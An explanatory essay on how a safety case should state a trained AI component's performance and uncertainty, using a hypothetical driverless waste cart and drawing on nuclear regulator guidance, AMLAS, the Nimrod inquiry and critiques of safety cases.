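# Stating the performance and uncertainty of an AI component in a safety case, and how assessors judge the statement

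## What is a safety case, and what does it have to say about an AI component?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear, rail and aerospace companies have prepared safety cases for decades, usually as a summary report supported by calculations, test records and operating instructions. Some of the systems they now have to justify contain artificial intelligence, usually a trained model, which is software that gets its behaviour from examples and not from rules a programmer wrote down. Whoever prepares the case for such a system has to state how well the model does its job and how much about it is still unknown.

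Safety engineers build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. *Safety cases*, the June 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a claim as an assertion that an organisation can show to be true with appropriate confidence. An argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to its support. Evidence is the underlying facts, such as test results, calculations and operating experience.

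Suppose a company wants to run a driverless cart that carries drums of waste between two buildings. A camera films the path ahead, and a trained model detects whether a person is in the picture. One claim might be that the cart stops before it touches anyone who steps in front of it. The argument would be that the model detects a person at ten metres or more and the brakes stop a loaded cart within four metres, so the cart never reaches the person. The evidence would include measured braking distances and a test in which the model detected the person in 990 of 1,000 photographs of people on the site.

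Once the reasoning is written down, readers can easily challenge it. They can ask whether the brakes work as well on a wet floor, whether anyone took photographs at night, or about the other ten. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) make such challenges a formal step in their safety-argument templates, which they wrote for Britain's defence laboratory and which cover autonomous systems with machine-learned parts. They call any reason to doubt a claim a "defeater", and they expect engineers to write the defeaters into the case and answer them. They also point out that a top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute. Engineers have to break it down into more precise claims until a test or calculation could settle each one at the lowest level.

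### Who writes it and who judges it

The safety case belongs to the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for the system's safety. On a nuclear site this is the licence holder, which cannot delegate the responsibility, according to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft from July. If the dutyholder buys the model from a supplier, the supplier may do much of the work, but legal accountability stays with the dutyholder, as ONR (2024) stated in its policy on AI.

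An assessor is anyone independent of the case's writers who judges it, such as a regulator's inspector, a certification body or an outside evaluator. ONR (2026) explained when it consulted on the new principles that safety cases are primarily for operators rather than regulators, because managers and plant staff need them to run the plant safely. ONR's guide for inspectors also cites Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash and wanted the requirement for a safety case to make people think hard about how to reduce risk.

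Many authorities publish requirements and check that the design meets them, without asking for an argument. Under this rule-based approval, the applicant shows detailed conformance to a standard, whose writers have already decided what is good enough. Under goal-setting regulation, the law fixes the outcome and leaves the means open, so the authority needs an argument that the chosen means achieve it. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 obliges employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually express as reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An employer must take a further precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Most nuclear licence conditions also set goals and leave the specifics to the dutyholder, as ONR notes in its inspection guide on safety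 documentation.

ALARP has no fixed pass mark, but inspectors use numbers as a guide. In the framework behind the draft principles, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the question is whether the dutyholder could reasonably do more to reduce the risk.

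ONR treats its regime as technology-neutral, so a dutyholder may propose a trained AI model without waiting for a standard to cover it. (The guide's one passage on AI is about using it to prepare the safety case itself, which ONR wants the dutyholder to be open about.) The dutyholder must, however, work out how much evidence is enough while good practice for the technology is still unsettled. Bloomfield and colleagues saw the same shift towards outcome-based assurance in other industries with novel technology, including aviation and self-driving vehicles.

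### Why a trained model fits the form badly

Conventional safety engineering assumes that engineers can specify what each part should do and trace every requirement to the part of the design that meets it. For example, a pressure controller might contain a line of code that opens a valve above ten bar. An engineer can read that line, test the controller just below and just above ten bar, and reasonably infer what it will do at six. If the threshold is wrong, a programmer can correct it without changing the rest of the program.

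Very little of this carries over to the cart's model. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the British safety consultancy Adelard, explains the reasons in detail. The first problem is that nobody can write a specification that covers every possible picture. It would have to settle, for example, whether a reflection counts as a person, or a leg sticking out from behind a drum. Adelard remarks that if engineers could give an exact rule for every input, they could probably program the rule and do without AI. So developers state the requirement loosely ("detect people") and gather examples, which become the working specification, including any mistakes and gaps they contain.

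Training then converts the examples into a very large set of numerical weights. No single weight stands for "crouching worker", so when the model misses a crouching worker, there is no faulty line of code to fix. The developers can add pictures of people crouching and train the model again, but this changes its behaviour on all inputs, including those it already handled correctly, and nobody can predict how the behaviour will change for anything beyond the simplest models.

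Testing is also less conclusive. A model may give different answers for two nearly identical pictures, so a correct answer on one is weak evidence about similar pictures, whereas the valve test at ten bar did settle what happens at six. Adelard notes that the errors of a model that no longer learns are systematic in principle, since the same picture always produces the same answer. Engineers nevertheless treat the errors as random because they cannot characterise which pictures cause them. This is sensible and lets them use statistics, but the randomness reflects gaps in their knowledge rather than a known property of the model.

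*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider break with tradition for models that generate text or act as agents. Developers discover what these models can do only after training, the models' behaviour changes with the wording of a prompt, and a supplier may update a model without telling the company that relies on it. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so evaluators compare the model with an existing system that was never certified either.

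How much of this applies depends on the model. The cart's detector has one narrow job and does not change in service, so it will not develop unexpected abilities. But it still lacks a specification, and its errors still cannot be traced. Lee and colleagues grant that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual change in service. However, when an older system failed, it was usually possible to identify the part responsible.

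### The component and the system around it

The AI component is the trained model together with its immediate software. For the cart, this is the detector and the code that feeds it pictures and passes on its outputs. The system is everything that affects whether somebody gets hurt: the camera, the brakes, the speed limiter, a bumper switch that cuts the power on contact, the floor markings, the supervisor with a stop button, and the people who maintain all of it. Adelard also counts collecting data and training the model as part of the system, since that work shapes what the component does.

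Safety is a property of the whole system. A vehicle with worn brakes is unsafe even if its obstacle detector is flawless, and a mediocre detector may do no harm on a slow cart with a working bumper switch. Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build sufficient confidence in the AI component alone, so it expects the justification to rest mainly on the wider system and its ability to tolerate AI failures, or to catch them and recover.

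The dutyholder still has to examine the component. A detector that is nearly always wrong should not be used in any system, even if the other parts can compensate for its errors. The safeguards also need their own evidence. A human supervisor helps only if that person can recognise trouble and act in time, and a supervisor with half a second to press a stop button provides little protection.

Under ONR's 2024 policy, how much the case should contain about the component depends on how much the safety argument relies on it. Where conventional measures run in parallel and can control the risk, the dutyholder has to explain only enough to show that a failure of the AI could not lead to harm. Where the AI performs a safety-critical function, ONR expects correspondingly more. When ONR published the policy in April 2024, nobody in Britain's civil nuclear sector was using AI for a critical safety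 function. In the cart example, the account of the detector can be fairly short if the cart is slow and has a good bumper, but a fast cart with no bumper needs a fuller account because people's lives then depend on how good the evidence from those 990 photographs is.

### Performance, chance, ignorance and residual risk

Discussions of how good an AI component is tend to run four different things together. A commuter's bus is enough to pull them apart.

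The performance level is how often the bus comes on time over the long run, say nine mornings in ten. It is a fact about the bus service, whether or not anyone has measured it.

Because of random variation, a commuter who knows the nine-in-ten figure exactly still cannot tell whether tomorrow's bus will be late. Two late buses in one week may be due to chance alone. For a model that does not change, the variation comes from outside the model, such as who steps into the path, what they are wearing and how well lit they are.

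A newcomer who has caught the bus five times, and found it punctual every time, still lacks knowledge about its true performance. The long-run rate could be nine in ten or 99 in 100, and five rides are too few to tell which. More rides would narrow the range, but if they all take place in June, they won't show much about how punctual the bus is in January snow. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of ignorance. A statistical method can quantify doubt that comes from limited data, while doubt about whether the assumptions hold has to be identified by searching for defeaters.

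Residual risk is the harm still expected after all precautions have been taken. A commuter travelling to an exam might take an earlier bus and carry taxi fare, but would still have a small chance of missing the exam. The size of a residual risk is separate from how well anyone knows it. An engineer who knows the risk precisely and finds it too high needs to add another safeguard to the cart, while one whose low estimate rests on thin evidence first needs more evidence.

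Test results usually appear in a safety case as a point estimate, a confidence bound or both. The point estimate is the best guess from the data, which is 99% for the cart's detector. A confidence bound is a more cautious figure that allows for chance in the choice of test photographs. A 95% lower bound comes from a procedure that, over many repeats of the test, would give a figure no higher than the true rate at least 95% of the time.

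### A test score is not yet a reliability claim

The detector's 99% is the success rate measured for one model on 1,000 photographs. A numerical reliability claim instead gives the probability that the component will fail in future service, either each time it is called on or per hour of operation. The claim is meant to be multiplied by another quantity in a calculation.

Nuclear engineers do this multiplication in a probabilistic safety analysis, which combines the frequency of faults with the failure probabilities of the safeguards against them. ONR's draft principles set levels against which the result is compared. For any one person's yearly risk of death from radiation accidents, the unacceptable region begins at 1 in 10,000. A fault might occur once in ten years and kill someone unless a single protective device works. If the device fails once in 1,000 demands, the yearly risk is 1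 in 10,000, at that boundary. If engineers assume that failure rate but the device actually fails once in 100 demands, the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, and the error can't be detected from the calculation alone.

A score of 99% on a test is measured per picture, so it can't be entered in the calculation as one failure in 100 demands. For the cart, a demand is a person stepping out, and the camera may take dozens of pictures while that happens. The ten misses in the test might be single frames of ten different people, each of whom the model would have detected a moment later. They might also all be of one worker in dark overalls whom it never detects. The score is the same in both cases, but the second is much more dangerous for the worker.

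The source of the photographs also matters. Developers often split one collection into a part for training and a part for testing. Adelard accepts a good score on the test part as evidence that the model fits the collection, but not that it will behave as intended in use, because any systematic flaw in the collection will be in both parts. Adelard gives the example of a model that is meant to find anomalies in medical X-rays but instead learns to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive examples. Such a model could score very well on test images from the same source and be useless anywhere else. The confidence value that some models attach to each answer doesn't solve this problem, since Adelard finds little evidence of how those values relate to the probability of being right.

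Adelard judges that, for all but the simplest applications, an AI component cannot at present be as reliable as conventional software, whether reliability is measured as a probability of failure on demand or per year. It still expects developers to test every trained model and to work out carefully which claims the results can support. The cart's dutyholder could report the 990 out of 1,000, explain each of the ten misses, and use only the bumper switch's failure rate in the risk calculation.

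## Why state performance and uncertainty openly instead of simply claiming the system is safe?

If the cart's dutyholder wrote only "the detector reliably detects people" to save effort, and left the result of 990 out of 1,000 in a file, a reader couldn't tell how much testing supported the claim, even if the claim were true. A company that had tried its detector on twenty photographs could write the same sentence as one that had used twenty thousand.

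Developers usually know far more about a product than the people who judge its safety case. In his 2011 slides, Tim Kelly of the University of York gives this as a reason for having safety cases, and concludes that developers must set out the assumptions and judgements behind their evidence. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), an earlier ONR guide for its inspectors, says a case should give a balanced view of what its writers know and clearly identify potential weaknesses, for instance in the summary. An unbalanced case can mislead the people who use it to make decisions, and it won't show them where more work is needed. Undue pessimism is also a fault, so a dutyholder can't satisfy ONR by expressing equal doubt about everything.

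Being open about performance means stating the figure and its uncertainty together. A figure of "99%", given without the number of test photographs or who took them, is hardly more informative than the word "reliably".

### Who needs the figure

The engineer who chooses the cart's bumper switch needs to know how often the switch will have to work, and when. The designer needs to know how the detector fails at least as much as how often. If the ten misses were scattered among different people, the software could combine several frames before treating the path as clear. Combining frames wouldn't help if the detector never sees one worker in dark overalls, but a bright jacket might.

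Even both together don't cover accidents that happen without any component failing. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson stresses that such accidents can happen in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from around 2011. She describes an analysis of a missile defence system that found so many routes to an accidental launch that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of those scenarios, every component was doing what its designers intended. The cart could hit somebody in the same way if its braking software ignored the detector while the cart was reversing, and an honest detection rate wouldn't reveal that risk.

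Stating uncertainty openly helps assessors, who have limited time, decide where to look first. If the dutyholder admits that nobody took photographs at night, the assessor can start there. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends separating the argument about risk from the argument about confidence, which gives the reasons for believing the evidence, and linking the two where confidence needs support. When authors mix them, he finds, the result is often long and rambling, and readers lose the main argument. Authors can disclose only the doubts they have had, however, so assessors should spend some of the time saved looking for problems the authors didn't think of.

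A stated failure rate also helps assessors compare the AI with what it replaces. If people drive the carts now, assessors can at least start to compare "the cart fails to stop for one person in so many" with human driving, which they can't do with "the cart is safe". Lee and colleagues argue that explicit claims and baselines let reviewers judge risk consistently across different systems. However, the human figure is often missing. Nobody has tested the drivers on those 1,000 photographs, and such a test would not reflect real driving, where a driver sees a moving scene and can slow down when unsure. A fair comparison needs the same outcome counted for both, such as near misses per thousand trips, so the dutyholder has to measure the old method as well as the new one.

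A stated figure also gives the people running the cart in three years a baseline to check its performance against. Without one, staff can get used to a slow decline. Lee and colleagues want claims linked to live measurements for this reason, particularly where a supplier can change the model. But measuring performance in service is hard, because when the detector misses a worker who then steps aside, no alarm goes off and nobody records the miss. The baseline is therefore useful only if someone periodically repeats the test or reviews recordings to find the people the detector overlooked.

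Finally, a figure gives a buyer something to enforce. If a contract requires the detector to find people in at least 98% of photographs taken by the buyer, the buyer has clear grounds for returning a detector that falls short. If the contract only requires the detector to be "safe", the supplier can dispute what that means. The benefit is limited, because the buyer has to check the detector's performance, the dutyholder stays legally responsible, and a refund doesn't help an injured worker.

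### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed and ignited on a hot air duct. Much of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry, is about the aircraft's safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had prepared between 2001 and 2005.

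The Nimrod safety case listed the fire risk as hazard H73. But BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. According to the Nimrod Review's executive summary, the company gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the work properly, and deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained undone. The project team did not read the reports carefully and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

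This is a strong argument for disclosure. Reviewers would have found it very hard to approve the safety case without question if it had included the sentence "We have not finished assessing four hazards in ten." Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

The sentence alone may not have been enough. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. People who already believe a system is safe can read about an open hazard and see only unfinished paperwork. Haddon-Cave also lists fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had alarmed nobody. People could easily come to trust a trained model in the same way after a high test score and an uneventful first year.

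Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". He also endorsed advice from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where they are not yet controlled well enough. He wanted the documents to be much shorter, because he found that some military safety cases were long partly to justify the invoice and look substantial, and that they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Including everything can therefore defeat the purpose of openness. If a dutyholder disclosed the dark overalls only on page 1,140, the assessor could be no better informed than if the dutyholder had left them out.

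### What a number can do to its readers

Some of the objections to openness are objections to numbers. The first is that a figure can look more exact than it is. ONR's inspectors have seen this in practice. The 2022 guide describes probabilistic safety analyses that look impressive but rest on insufficient or unreliable data, which the summary doesn't make clear. It also describes dutyholders using the results of these analyses to justify doing nothing. According to the guide, an unsupported assumption made early in a case can also turn up in later sections as a fact.

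A safety case can state the uncertainty beside the performance figure, and some experimental evidence counts against replacing figures with words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%. Readers tended to take the phrase as much less certain than that, even when they could look up the definition. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the number alongside the words.

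A dutyholder may also fear losing the reader's trust by admitting doubt. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Readers noticed when a figure was reported with uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. The results are encouraging but not decisive, because the participants were ordinary readers of news and statistics, while assessors have more training and are expected to be sceptical.

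Putting a range beside the figure only partly answers the objection of false precision. The range around 99% accounts for chance, but not for a test on the wrong photographs, such as photographs of people who had been asked to stand still. It may even make things worse if readers assume it covers all the uncertainty. The objection therefore still applies to any figure that appears without a plain sentence about what the range leaves out. That sentence has to be in the summary, where the decision-makers will read it.

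Anchoring is a harder objection to answer. People who have a number in mind tend to stay near it when they make their own estimate, even if they know the number is arbitrary. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked German legal professionals to roll a pair of dice, loaded to show a total of three or nine, and then to consider whether a shoplifter's sentence should be more or fewer months than that total. Those who rolled a nine went on to propose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a three proposed about five. If an arbitrary number can influence lawyers, a dutyholder's carefully prepared 99% can presumably influence an engineer. It seems sensible for assessors to write down their own estimate before looking at the dutyholder's figure, but they eventually have to read the case, and they will see the figure even if it has a caveat next to it. The objection therefore stands,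 but "the system is safe" is also an anchor, and it gives the assessor less information.

A stated figure can also become a target. If the buyer insists on 98%, the developers have a reason to drop the blurred photographs as "unrepresentative", which raises the score without making the cart any safer. Dutyholders can do something similar without intending to deceive. ONR reports cases in which they met a numerical target and claimed on that basis that the risk was ALARP, without asking what more they could reasonably do. An outsider who chooses the test photographs can stop developers from dropping the blurred ones. The dutyholders' mistake has to be caught by an assessor who keeps asking what else they could do after the figure has come out well, though neither remedy removes the incentive to aim for the figure.

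The last worry about numbers is that focusing on them can crowd out engineering judgement. In a thread called *The Next Accident Awaits*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list warned that purely goal-based regimes can shift effort from good design to quantitative assessment, though they added that this depends a good deal on how the industry sets its goals. Participants in a British nuclear sandbox, an exercise in which regulators and industry worked through trial uses of AI, also worried that reliability numbers could encourage the wrong behaviour. For example, a team might well spend a month improving the detector from 99% to 99.2% instead of lowering the cart's speed limit, which would take an afternoon.

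Still, expert judgement has a poor record too. ONR observes that dutyholders who fall back on it usually find that it supports their claim, and seldom conclude that the plant needs further investment. Sound judgement should sometimes lead to the opposite conclusion. The objection is a good reason not to rely on the figure alone, but it gives little reason to leave the figure out.

### Leveson's objection

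Leveson's criticism is more fundamental because it applies whether or not the case contains numbers. She writes that people can always argue that something is safe and find some evidence for it. Because of confirmation bias, people notice and interpret evidence in ways that suit the goal they have been set, so engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe will find that it is. She concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of an argument for safety. Instead, she wants engineers to look for ways a system could become dangerous and design constraints to prevent them.

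The cart's developers have to decide which photographs belong in the test, whether a half-hidden leg counts as a person, and when to stop testing. They can make every one of those decisions in good faith and still bias the result in the same direction each time. The resulting 99% figure won't show that bias, so it may be more misleading than a vague assurance, which readers can at least recognize as an opinion.

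She overstates part of her case when she writes that the Nimrod inquiry placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave blamed how people had produced and checked the Nimrod safety case, along with decades of design flaws and organisational failure. He recommended that the Ministry keep the concept, and in 2017 he still called safety cases invaluable. But he agreed with her about the bias. One of the twelve shortcomings he found in military safety cases was that they set out to argue that an aircraft was safe and became self-fulfilling prophecies.

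Defenders of safety cases mostly concede this point too. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the common criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write the case only after the system is finished, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. A contributor to the same mailing list disagreed in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saying that the assessors he respected worked in much the same way under safety-case regimes as in civil aerospace, and that he saw no systematic bias in either. This is one practitioner's impression of colleagues he rates highly, and it concerns the people who judge cases, whereas Leveson's complaint is mainly about the people who write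 them.

Hawkins gives the fullest reply. In his method, a safety case's writers look for defeaters as they write. Each time they break a claim into smaller ones, they find and answer the challenges before going further. In his worked example, they write that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use", define each of those terms, and treat the claim as a question to investigate. He borrows two devices from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would not hold, and a qualifier is a phrase that states how strongly it holds. For the cart, a rebuttal might be that steam from a nearby vent sometimes blurs the picture. If the developers can't show that the detector works in steam, they have to narrow the claim to clear air, and somebody has to decide what the cart does when the vent is running.

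Recording evidence against the claim in this way helps because readers can see what the authors considered, and an empty list of rebuttals is suspicious. But the authors, who want the cart to run, still choose which rebuttals to write down. They may well list several objections they can answer and overlook another.

That leaves independent challenge, which is also a stage in Hawkins's method. Kelly, whom Haddon-Cave quotes with approval, says that building a case and attacking it take different skills, and that the skills for attacking it are too often missing. The Nimrod's independent adviser, QinetiQ, had not written the reports, but it had not read them either. Nobody on the project had the task of proving the aircraft dangerous.

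It is uncertain how well any of this works. Leveson says there is almost no evidence that safety cases are effective, and their supporters do not really dispute this. Buhl and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence either way and that it is hard to produce, although practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Confirmation bias therefore remains an objection, and it applies to an openly stated figure as much as to a bare assurance. But an outsider can test the figure, unlike the assurance. For example, the cart's dutyholder could give someone with no stake in the project a camera, a week and a variety of overalls, ask them to find people the detector misses, and report what they find next to the 99%.

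## What must a usable performance statement contain?

The performance statement is the part of a safety case that says how well the AI component does its task, on what evidence, and within what limits. For the waste cart, it has so far consisted of one result, 990 detections in 1,000 photographs. To be usable, it must also specify what counts as a detection, who took the photographs, which version of the model was tested, and what protects the people in the other ten photographs. Otherwise, an assessor would have to ask for this information.

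### The task and the conditions

The statement should begin with the component's task and how far the system relies on the component to do it. "Detects people" could mean drawing a box around each person or only registering that someone is present, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. How good the model has to be depends on how far the system relies on it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out the University of York's method for building a safety argument around a trained model. They let engineers set less demanding requirements for the model where another component provides backup, and they expect engineers to allow for people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. In their example of cancer screening, the requirements depend on how closely an independent clinician checks the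 output. If the statement omits this, a reader can't tell whether a clinician would check for a tumour the model missed or the tumour would go untreated.

The statement must also give the operating domain, the range of inputs and conditions for which it is meant to hold. Adelard distinguishes the inputs on which a component can run from those on which it should be right, and also asks what it does with any other input. The distinction matters because a detector meant for daylight will still give an answer when its camera sends pictures taken at night. If the domain isn't stated, readers will assume one, probably wider than intended. Some of its limits are easy to overlook. Hawkins and colleagues note that models predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which shift with demand for beds. A performance figure from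 one hospital could therefore be wrong at another, even for the same software and disease.

### Misses, false alarms and the setting between them

A detector can miss something that is there or raise a false alarm. Most models give each input a score, and the developers choose a threshold, called the operating point, above which the score counts as a detection. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms.

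Suppose a model reads 1,000 weld radiographs, of which 20 show a serious defect. With invented but plausible figures, three settings of the same model might give these results:

| Threshold | Defects found (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Films a person must read | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 196 | 215 | 80.3% |
| Middle | 18 | 49 | 67 | 94.9% |
| High | 15 | 10 | 25 | 98.5% |

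Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure here. In the last column, it rises as the model misses more defects, and a program that cleared every film would score 98%. The detection rate alone is also inadequate, because a program that flagged every film would score 100%. The statement needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), an April report on trial applications of AI in nuclear installations, treats this as a trade-off between efficiency and safety. False alarms cause rework and misses leave defects in place, so the dutyholder has to choose the balance when it writes the requirements. But false alarms can also reduce safety, because a radiographer who has just read 196 clean films may well give the next flagged one less attention.

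Errors of the same kind can also differ in seriousness. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 does less harm than reading it as 70. They also reproduce results from a system that sorts patients with retinal disease by urgency. The system classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one of the human specialists did so 20 times on the same cases. This comparison is more useful than two accuracy figures because it counts the mistake that could lead to a patient losing their sight. However, it covers only one type of mistake and one specialist, and the specialists' results differed from one another.

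### Where the figure came from

The statement should say where the test data came from, how much there was and who controlled it. If developers can see the final test, they tend to fix the model's handling of those examples, and the score then shows little about how it handles new ones. Hawkins and colleagues want testing to be more independent of development when the stakes are higher. This might mean using data from different hospitals, or having a separate team or organisation run the test.

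A performance statement also needs to include how the test cases were labelled, because labellers can be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled images. When the researchers replaced majority voting with adjudication between the same specialists, the measured errors of the same model fell by 30%. Without the labelling method, a reader may blame the model for the labellers' mistakes, or count it as correct when it makes the same mistakes.

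The statement should give the result as raw counts with a confidence bound. Results of 99 out of 100 and 990 out of 1,000 are both 99%, but the 95% lower bound is about 95% for the smaller test and about 98% for the larger.

An overall result can hide poor performance in particular conditions or groups. If a detector finds 99.5% of people in dry weather and 85% in heavy rain, and heavy rain makes up 5% of the test, the overall figure is 98.8%. Hawkins and colleagues give a real example of an unbalanced dataset. A DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure was trained on data in which 93.6% of the patients were male. The model's overall performance could be a poor guide to how well it works for women.

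In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose dividing the operating domain by conditions such as rain, wind and time of day, and recording for each combination how often the component succeeded, how often it failed and how much uncertainty remains. For a yes-or-no outcome, their usual formula for the uncertainty is 2 ÷ (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of results collected in that situation. The uncertainty is therefore 0.002 with 998 daytime results, but 0.2 with eight results from rainy nights, even if all eight were successes. To get an overall figure, they weight each situation by how often they believe it occurs. When they applied the method to a detector trained on road images, it revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single pooled rate had hidden.

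The formula measures only the amount of evidence, so eight hundred pictures of one rainy night would bring the uncertainty close to zero. The method also assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, so it can't reveal a weakness spread across the chosen categories, such as poor performance on people in dark overalls. The more subgroups a team inspects, the more likely one is to look bad by chance. It seems best to choose the subgroups before the test, based on what could hurt people, and to report the worst of them with its own counts.

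### What can put the figure out of date

A test result applies only to the exact model tested, so the statement should identify that model. Adelard says that even the order of the training examples can significantly affect what a model learns, and concludes that any change to the training process probably calls for complete revalidation. For changes in general, ONR wants a proportionate assessment of each one, since not every change needs full revalidation. The two positions are compatible if the lighter treatment is for changes that don't alter the model or its inputs. Under either approach, nobody can judge how much revalidation is needed if the model is identified only as "the detector" and the supplier has sent three updates since the test.

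The statement should then describe known failure modes in enough detail for an engineer to design around them. The rate does not count some errors. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. When researchers applied AMLAS to it, a hazard emerged during deployment that nobody had identified at the design stage. The system recognised the cancer correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue, so a score based on correct diagnoses would have counted every such case as a success.

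The
statement must also record the assumptions behind the performance claim. For a pedestrian detector developed using only daylight images, one assumption is that there is enough light. Hawkins and colleagues propose that the car measure the light level and return control to the driver when it drops too low. If nobody writes the assumption down, the car has no such check and keeps using the detector at dusk.

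Finally, the statement must say what remains unknown and which safeguard covers it. If nobody has tested the cart's detector in snow, the statement should say so and add that the cart stays indoors when it snows. Otherwise, readers may assume that snow is not a problem. The safeguard must work in the cases where the model fails, which is easy to get wrong, as one of the nuclear applications below shows. ONR suggests starting with strict controls where the component's reliability is very uncertain, and relaxing them as experience shows which ones are unnecessary.

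### From a hazard to a test: AMLAS and the stop sign

Many of these items are hard to add at the end because they depend on decisions made long before the test. AMLAS ties them to the development work in six stages: assurance scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Paterson and colleagues demonstrate it on a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs.

The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and drives into a junction. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then divide that number by the number of stop signs the car will meet over that distance. If they allowed one miss and expected 200 signs (both figures are invented), the acceptable miss rate would be one sign in 200.

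But like the cart's detector, the model processes one camera frame at a time. The engineers therefore work out how many frames the car needs to reach a decision, and how far from a stop sign it must start braking at its top speed on a bad road. Paterson and colleagues conclude that the model must detect any stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They don't show the arithmetic behind the 95%, so a reader can follow the kind of reasoning but can't check the number.

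The model must meet two more requirements. The probability of detecting a stop sign that isn't there must be below 1% in each frame, because needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. The model must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, since a sign that applies only to an exit lane shouldn't stop a car on the motorway. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, a 1% false detection rate could still produce a false sign about every three seconds. The 1% requirement therefore makes sense only if the rest of the system requires several detections before the car brakes, which is another reason to describe how the system relies on the component before giving any figure.

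*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), applies ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification for AI safety in road vehicles, to the same example. Hawkins also led the original AMLAS guidance, so the close match between the two is not independent support for either. One difference is the BSI version's requirement that, where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the component must report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames, or that a false detection matters only when the model is more than 99% sure. Under the second reading, a model could report a nonexistent sign in every frame at 98% confidence and still pass, so two teams could test the same model and reach opposite verdicts.

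ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to tell whoever is responsible for the whole vehicle when the AI meets its requirements in only part of its input space, so that other parts of the vehicle can compensate. A performance statement needs the same information under operating domain and known failure modes.

The next step turns the requirements for the car into something a developer can measure on images. Both versions require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, between 0 and 1, combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit the signs. However, it summarises performance over a range of thresholds, while the car runs at one, and well-fitted boxes can offset missed signs. Hawkins and colleagues had themselves warned in 2021 that relying too heavily on a single measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance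 criteria but still behave in unintended ways.

Paterson et al. and Hawkins ask for proof that the 0.90 threshold satisfies the original requirements. For the position limit, they propose to show that box errors large enough to push the score below 0.90 also break the 1.2-metre limit. A safety case needs the reverse, that a model which breaks the 1.2-metre limit also scores below 0.90. It would be simpler to report the three original measures next to the composite one.

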